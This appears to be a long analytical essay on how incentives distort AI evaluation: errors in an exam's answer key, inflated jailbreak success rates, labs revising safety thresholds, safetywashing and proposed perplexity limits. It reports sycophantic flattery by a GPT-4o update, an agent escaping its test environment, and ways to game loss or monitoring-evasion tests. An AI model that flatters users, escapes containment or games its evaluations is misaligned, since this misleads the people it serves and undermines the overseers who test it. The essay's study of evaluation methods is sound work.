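The filter also makes the models used in it look weaker than they are, because the organisers kept the questions that those models had missed, sometimes by bad luck. The organisers say the low early scores were "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small gains near zero.

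### The audit of chemistry and biology

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its agent Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence about each answer, and independent specialists took part. Ríos reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the first figure as 29%.

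FutureHouse blamed the selection rule and the brief reviews, which it thought had favoured "gotcha" questions, such as one about the rarest noble gas on Earth in a particular year. A model could get that question wrong and still supply all the chemistry a researcher needs, so the prize seems to have distorted both the questions people wrote and the resulting score.

The audit covered about an eighth of the exam. It left out mathematics, which makes up 41% of the questions and in which a calculation can often settle a dispute. It also relied partly on FutureHouse's own tool, an agent that searches papers and may mark a correct answer wrong if it comes from unpublished laboratory work.

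The exam's organisers made a similar point in their reply. They had based some questions on contributors' hands-on research, and some multiple-choice questions required only the most plausible option. They cited a further review in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed, so the organisers want several reviewers for each question and a reply from the question's author.

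They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. To get this figure, they had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of questions. They used the results to remove or revise questions with similar faults, then repeated the audit on a new sample.

The organisers are right that a lone objector can be mistaken. But the question's author helped reach the consensus and had an interest in defending the answer, which may have lowered the rate. The argument about hands-on experience is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' claim that every answer is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

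If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that got everything right would score about 85%. These errors hardly mattered when the best models scored below 10%, but now that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%, a gap of a few points between two leading models could come from errors in the key.

### Corrected versions

After *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) launched, the organisers ran a bounty programme for people who reported errors, which gave outsiders a reason to look for bad questions instead of writing new questions. The early version had 3,000 questions, and the later public set has 2,500. The organisers have also announced HLE-Rolling, which they plan to keep correcting and extending.

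FutureHouse released a smaller "Gold" set of chemistry and biology questions that both human experts and Crow, an AI agent, had validated. But this set probably leaves out some questions whose correct answers are hard for AI to find, because Crow had to confirm every answer.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They left 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions fixed notation or the writer's explanation rather than a wrong answer.

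One of their corrections shows how the filter can favour questions with wrong answer keys. The question was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model did both jobs. The key gave a rate below 100% because hardware can introduce tiny numerical differences, but in theory the rate is exactly 100%. A model that gave the theoretical answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

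Eight leading models scored 7–10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, these figures suggest that very roughly a quarter of the questions were faulty.

Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and benefits when models score higher. They had AI models attempt each question several times and used disagreement with the answer key as one sign of a possible error. Human experts made the final decisions, but this procedure is still more likely to catch mistakes that lowered models' scores than mistakes that raised them.

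### What an attack success rate counts

Red-teamers have no answer key. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced a prohibited answer. Researchers often count goals instead of attempts, where a goal is one prohibited request and counts as a success if any of the allowed tries works. Researchers who invent a new attack have a reason to prefer a high rate.

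An attack's success rate depends first on who chose the goals. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. Depending on the model, 31–52% of them counted as successes without any attack. A model hasn't failed if it answers a harmless request, and some of these were plainly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of ten requests about politics would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules if a model had complied, yet the earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in that category.

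A list of goals can also reward repetition. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, ask for bomb-making instructions. An attack that works only on those requests could still score 24 successes.

The number of tries can matter even more. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues checked, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The new method got 392 tries at each goal, and the older one got only one. If each try has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

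They then submitted each of the 160 requests 50 times to one of the tested models, without any attack. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% on that model. Different judges scored the two results, so the five-point gap means little, but a sophisticated attack should clearly beat plain repetition.

Giving an attack many tries can be reasonable, because a determined person can also ask again, but each attack in a comparison should get the same number. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one attack led another by 32 points when it had up to 25 tries and the other had one. When each had at most five tries, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The team had also changed how the first attack searched for a successful prompt, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

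Someone also has to decide whether an answer was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack on three models, with 50 requests each. Software that looks for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0%. An AI judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted four, or 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies that the team reviewed only restated the request, and the software could count these as successes because they contained no refusal.

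In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic judges the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's models. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge gave the older model a higher rate than the newer one, 4.4% against 1.9%. Another gave the newer model the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%, largely because it counted refusals that mentioned a dangerous subject as successful attacks. At least one of these rankings must be wrong. A member of the team labelled the same replies by hand and found little difference between the models, though one person's labels are not a final standard.

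Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and many of the rest borrowed one or let the judge decide what counted as harm.

A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, a model that never gives a harmful reply will still appear to fail on about 63% of goals after 100 independent tries at each.

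### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The rates must describe comparable quantities, which rules out comparing one try with 392. They liken that mismatch to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another. Each rate must also be measured accurately, so the requests have to be harmful and the judge's errors must not favour one side.

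They show the effect of the judge with this formula for a single try at each goal:

expected measured rate = *t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate of the attacks, *t* is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. For the first model, *t* is 76% and *f* is 16%, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, *t* is 90% and *f* is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the second model looks much less safe.

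The team therefore asks researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. It also accepts that red-teaming can be useful without a success rate, because a single real example proves that a weakness exists. All of the team's members work for Microsoft, which sells AI products and might welcome doubts about high attack success rates, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

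### Successes that would not help an attacker

Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim that one attack worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. To see how common this was, they hired five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models on a scale from 0 (no successful attack) to 1 (a complete one). They then compared these ratings with the scores of automatic judges.

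Software that checked only for refusals scored the replies 0.48 too high on average. Its ranking of the attacks was also closer to the reverse of the human ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so its answers were often of little use even when it stopped refusing.

The team's own judge, StrongREJECT, uses this formula:

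score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A rambling reply with no useful details therefore scores zero, the same as a refusal. Scores from the version that applied these instructions directly were only 0.01 too high on average, and its ranking of attacks correlated with the human ranking at 0.85.

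Souly and colleagues blame the inflated claims on the lack of a good standard test. Campbell's law could also explain them, since researchers often choose the judge that scores their own attacks, but so could carelessness. Not all the errors favoured the attackers, since OpenAI's moderation tool scored the replies 0.16 too low.

The team had an interest in showing that StrongREJECT worked, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) later compared six judges and found that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on two datasets.

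### What pay and points reward

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models. Most of their red-teamers came from Mechanical Turk and earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, so they earned more by working faster, whether or not they found anything new. They also rated their own success. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Those workers may have been the most skilled, but the range of attacks in the dataset depended heavily on what they thought to try.

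Points can direct people's effort more precisely than pay. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions, earning points for completing any of 21 challenges. With so little time, a player who wants points should start with the challenges that look easiest for the points they offer. Awarding points for set challenges is a good way to cover a list of known concerns, but it is unlikely to uncover problems that the organisers haven't thought of.

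Prizes for volume would encourage repetition, but a contest can avoid this. In February 2025, Anthropic offered money to people who could get past a model's safeguards on all eight levels of a public challenge, so repeating one easy success earned nothing. Of 339 participants, four passed every level. This kind of prize concentrates effort on rare and serious failures and gives people much less reason to look for smaller ones.

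### Pressure in the other direction

A company about to launch a model would rather its own red team reported a low success rate. An in-house team could lower the rate by choosing easy goals, allowing one try instead of 100, or using a judge that misses real harm. Raising the cut-off for success can also lower the rate on its own. Wan and colleagues used one judge that rated replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when they counted only replies rated 5 instead of all those rated 3 or more.

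A small test can also look more reassuring than it should. If 50 independent attempts to break the model all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 failed attempts to bring that limit down to 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses how small evaluations leave a lot of uncertainty about rare failures.

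These reasons for suspicion don't show that any particular company has done any of this. In-house teams also have good reasons to be thorough, since a failure outsiders find after launch is more embarrassing and more expensive to fix. A company could make its own rate more believable by setting the goals, number of tries and judge before testing, then letting an outside team use the same ones.

### Strain on red-teamers

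Red-teamers read harmful material and also have to invent requests for it. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label or moderate such material, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's caution about raters applies to red-teamers too. Ganguli and colleagues reported that their own red-teamers enjoyed the work and wanted to make AI less harmful. But that report comes from the people who hired them, and anyone who found the work upsetting could stop, so it may not apply to people who depend on such a job.

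Tired or distressed red-teamers might stick to attacks they already know or avoid the most disturbing subjects. Coverage would then get worse while the number of attempts looked normal. A team could check for this by assigning subjects in random order and recording how many new kinds of failure each person finds early and late in a shift.

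## How laboratories act when a score decides a launch or a safety level

Managers at an AI laboratory use benchmark scores, user ratings and red-team results to decide whether to release a model. A launch brings in revenue, and a delay may let a competitor get ahead, so managers have reason to hope for results that support a launch. They want high scores on most tests, but a low score on a test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because a high score on that test may lead to costly safeguards or a postponed launch.

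### From test to launch

The large laboratories follow roughly the same steps. Staff test a candidate model and compare the results with a target or a safety threshold. A safety threshold is a result at which the laboratory has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Executives then make a decision, and the laboratory publishes a report, often called a system card.

| Step | Who usually does it | How they could influence the outcome |
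|---|---|---|
| Testing | The laboratory's staff, sometimes with outsiders | Choose the tasks, the number of attempts and how hard to push the model |
| Comparison with a threshold | Staff, using a threshold the company wrote | Interpret vague wording favourably, or revise it |
| Decision | Executives, with advice from a safety committee | Give more weight to the results they like |
| Publication | The company | Omit results, or publish them after the launch |

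The company whose model is being tested controls all four steps. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Under Anthropic's 2024 rules, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide. Somebody can object under either set of rules, but no outsider has a vote.

A laboratory can also easily get a low score on a dangerous ability by accident. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's puzzle games depended heavily on its reasoning effort. A team that tested for a dangerous ability at low effort could report an accurate score and still badly underestimate the model.

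### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a launch decision that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

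Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, including those of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and the group seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

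The laboratory's managers therefore had to choose between favourable figures and a vague feeling among experienced people, and they went with the figures. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Part of the explanation lies in how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, and this update added one from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 from users' thumbs, while a flattering answer gets 0.8 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight *w*, the totals are

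honest answer: 0.9 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w*

flattering answer: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w*

The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.2. Above that, training rewards flattery, even though nobody asked for it and the main signal still gives the honest answer a higher score. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes the new signals weakened the main one in a similar way. It also suspects that other changes in the update contributed, though each had looked beneficial alone.

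According to OpenAI, nobody tampered with the results. Users in the A/B test liked the model, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat their approval as proof that the model was good for them. The company mostly trusted a number too much, like the managers Manheim describes who forget that a measure is only a stand-in for their goal.

But there was probably also some indicator corruption. OpenAI judged the A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get good ratings. A model trained for approval should do well on a test of approval whether or not it has become more useful, so the A/B tests were a less independent check on this update than on earlier ones. OpenAI has not published the weights or the test results, so outsiders can't tell how much this mattered.

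OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block releases. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and explain the known limitations of small updates.

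Giving testers' impressions more weight is sensible, but an impression is harder for an outsider to check than a test score, and a manager under pressure to launch can more easily talk a tester out of it. OpenAI was lucky that flattery is so obvious. The company took days to notice a fault that affected huge numbers of conversations, and it might take far longer to notice one that appeared only when somebody asked for help with a weapon.

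### Thresholds that changed

Safety thresholds are supposed to let laboratories make hard decisions before a launch is at stake. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies have since revised their rules several times, sometimes when their models were close to the thresholds.

| Date | Change | Models at the time |
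|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extended the interval for retesting an improved model from three months to six | Anthropic still rated its models below the level that required stricter safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a source of severe risk | It had rated several models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have barred release |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its stricter security standard had to stop from stealing a model | It launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard eight days later |
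| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, whatever its rivals did, if its safeguards were inadequate | Claude Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of its automated tests for autonomous research |

The laboratories may have made these changes because they learned from experience. Written rules about a new technology are bound to contain mistakes that need correcting. Anthropic said that the longer interval would keep staff from having to rush the tests. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules, such as its ban on political campaigning, and it kept thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic loosened some thresholds but also added others, including one in March 2025 for more serious help with weapons.

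One can also read these changes as Anthropic adjusting its requirements when a model gets close to them. The May 2025 change is the most suspicious because of its timing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirement a week before it had to meet it. Anthropic considered the change minor, and it may have been. But the timing alone doesn't show the reason for the change, since a company would revise a standard just before the deadline whether it expected to miss the standard or had found it badly drafted.

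The February 2026 change was larger and more open. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had written a similar exception into its April 2025 framework that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly and kept its own protections stronger. The argument about competition is reasonable, since one laboratory's pause may only give the lead to a less careful one. But accepting it makes the threshold weakest when competition is strongest, which is when Campbell would expect the most pressure on it.

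Laboratories have sometimes acted against their commercial interest. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them. In one trial, participants asked to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% without it, and Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the risk. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its test environment. OpenAI was responding to the escape rather than to a score that crossed a threshold.

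Four revisions are too few to establish a pattern. A laboratory could make its changes more credible by applying each looser rule only to models it has not begun to train. It would then have to set the rule before it knew which of its models would benefit.

### Less time to test

Laboratories can also keep a threshold but spend less time testing whether a model crosses it. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but that they had not cut corners.

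In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days to assess models, instead of the months they had before. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had sped up the process, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

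METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release. It warned that its testing had been relatively short and had used simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. A cautious manager would want to know those higher scores when the test measures a dangerous ability.

Automation is a partial answer. Software can run thousands of tests overnight, but people have to think of a danger before they can automate a test for it, and the GPT-4 tester was describing dangers that took people time to find.

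The published report can also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google told *TechCrunch* that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. If so, the delay didn't make the model more dangerous, but people who used it during those weeks couldn't see the test results.

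### When a safety score measures ability

A laboratory can appear to be making progress on safety without doing anything specifically for safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting general improvements in a model as advances in safety. To see how often a safety benchmark would allow this, they gave 26 chat models ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to combine the results into a capability score, the weighted total that best captures how the models differ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

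| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
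| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because a total over many tests contains less noise than a single test and so tends to correlate better with other scores. Even so, a laboratory could expect to raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model.

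The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, has the same weakness. In its simplest form, it averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09 because the second is right more often. Across models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

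A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. A model that understands ethics or avoids false beliefs may well be safer, whatever caused the improvement. The objection is to laboratories claiming that such an improvement reflects extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues show that laboratories could mislead people in this way, but have little evidence about how often anyone does so deliberately. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting as a safety result one half of a bias benchmark that mainly tests ability. Their criticism also covers ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, one of the team, helped create.

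More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, which is probably the most useful result for anyone deciding on a launch. A laboratory that relied on general improvement to reduce sycophancy would have made it worse. These models are old and the relationship may have changed, but a year later GPT-4o's managers had good ability scores and no measure of sycophancy.

### What the safety tests leave out

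In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known, predefined risks. Only two looked for dangers that nobody had anticipated, and only 72 state which risks they leave out. If a laboratory tunes its model to pass the usual tests, the model may therefore be no safer against other risks, and Yu and colleagues cite Campbell's and Goodhart's laws on this point.

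Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed mainly count passes and failures, so a rude joke and instructions for making a poison can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

As a first step, they multiply a model's failure rate by how often people actually make such requests:

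estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 80.6% of requests involving violence and extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it looks slightly worse on violence. But sexual content makes up 5.93% of requests in a sample of real conversations, and violence only 0.79%. Multiplying each category's share of requests by the proportion the model didn't refuse suggests that it would comply with about 900 sexual requests and 150 violent ones in every 100,000. The published table gives roughly 120 sexual and 1,150 violent, which doesn't follow from its own inputs and reverses the order. The mistake doesn't affect the idea of weighting refusal rates by how common each kind of request is, but it shows why laboratories should check the arithmetic before basing a launch on a new kind of safety score.

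The formula works best for common, moderate harms. Hardly anyone asks for help with a biological weapon, so the estimated frequency would be tiny, and a manager who looked only at frequency would miss the worst risk. Yu and colleagues therefore want a measure of severity as well. They also recommend continuing to search for new dangers, for example through red-teaming open to anyone.

### A proposal to limit perplexity

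In late 2026 the largest laboratories began to argue about a measurement that no one had yet adopted as a limit. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. In November he proposed that laboratories agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a certain standard.

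Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the first correct token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better. OpenAI measures this on its own private source code, where GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

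Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed people's abilities, and each step up would require proof of adequate safeguards. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

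Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the measure has remained a useful guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But researchers have mostly used it to plan their own work, where a false figure would mislead only themselves. A limit based on it would give them a reason to understate the model's performance. Similarly, the British money supply had a steady relation to the economy, but this broke down when policymakers tried to control the money supply.

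Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an "excellent research tool" but says it has three drawbacks when used as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes the drawbacks in detail.

Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress between them.

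Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game, because a developer can change training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model. This is indicator corruption in the sense of Campbell's law. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, so it never writes one and its perplexity is infinite. A developer could do this less obviously by picking a harmless feature found in 1% of tokens and training the model to give those tokens a thousandth of their proper probability. The loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.07, and users might never notice.

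The last objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to allow more time for safety work could therefore push laboratories toward the riskier method.

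Pachocki had already acknowledged in his proposal that loss ignores advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between laboratories, and he wanted other measurements alongside it. Larsen and colleagues think that a neutral organisation could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts, and that auditors who read the training code would catch the crude tricks. They expect harder disputes over honest changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens. They also worry that laboratories would keep inventing better training methods during a pause and then use them all at once. They still support a limit as a start, if a reasonable third party enforces it.

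Kaplan suggests also tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would close the largest gap in the proposal, but the new measures have weaknesses. Anthropic adapted its capability index from one by Epoch AI and now builds it mostly from internal benchmarks. If a limit were set on that index, Anthropic would be choosing the tests that determine whether its own models exceed the limit. A laboratory could also get a reassuringly low score for evading monitoring by making little effort to get the model to do it.

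Both companies stand to gain from the choice of measure, and both gave something up by publishing loss figures they had kept secret. Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss alone are persuasive, and people could later check them. If laboratories adopt such a limit and he is right, reported loss will probably level off just short of the limit while other measures of ability keep rising.

### Outside evaluators

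Campbell wanted outsiders to check results, and every version of the perplexity proposal would need outside checkers. How useful they are depends on what they can see, who pays them and what they may publish.

Outside testers get widely varying access to models. Google DeepMind has let some of them turn down a model's safety filters, which helps them find out what the model could do if someone got past those filters. A tester who sees only the finished product may think a model can't do something when it is only refusing to. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards "embedded evaluations". Working more closely with a laboratory should give testers more information, but they may also find it harder to criticise people they work with every day.

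METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to models and computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked a report could give it less access next time.

Evaluators who get better access can also have less freedom to publish. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR received confidential information that it would not normally see, and in return OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR disclosed this so that readers could take it into account. Its later report on Anthropic was published with passages blacked out. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that those passages contain the equivalent of OpenAI's perplexity figures, but he says he has no inside knowledge.

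A dispute over OpenAI staff's contact with evaluators became public in October 2026. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, but he said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

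Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A laboratory has legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone steal or copy a model, and it can discipline staff who reveal them. But if employees think that a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A written agreement on what staff may tell evaluators, which both sides sign before testing starts, would reduce that risk.

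So far, laboratories have mostly decided for themselves whether to invite outsiders. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law of its kind. An auditor whose only task is to check whether a company followed its own safety framework would have to pass a company that rewrote a threshold a week before a launch and then met the new one.

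## How scores steer the choice of research problems

Process distortion can affect a whole field if researchers give up valuable work that no benchmark measures. This is hard to detect because nobody records the research that people decided not to do.

### Crowding onto a few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how far machine learning researchers concentrate on the same datasets, the collections of examples used to train and test models. They used data from Papers With Code, a website that tracks which papers use which datasets. Their main analysis covered 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets across 133 tasks.

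For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. If a task has *n* datasets and researchers have used dataset *i* *x*ᵢ times, then

*G* = (sum over all *i* and *j* of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|) / (2*n*² × average use)

The Gini coefficient for a task, multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for a small number of datasets *n*, is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has five datasets and 100 uses, of which 68 go to one dataset and eight to each of the others. The corrected coefficient is 0.60, the same as for the median task in 2020.

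After adjusting for each task's size and age, the team estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, that rise would increase the leading dataset's share from about 59% to 68%. The trend was weaker in language tasks, where its direction depended somewhat on the statistical model.

Researchers concentrate on a few datasets, and a shortage of new ones doesn't explain why. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were built for that task, but researchers used datasets from other tasks 57.8% of the time. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers used datasets developed for that task. Across the site, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

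Some concentration on shared datasets is healthy. Researchers can't compare methods without shared data, and few institutions can collect medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. For this reason, Koch and colleagues avoided judging many of the trends they found. Their figures show which datasets researchers used, but not what they would have studied otherwise.

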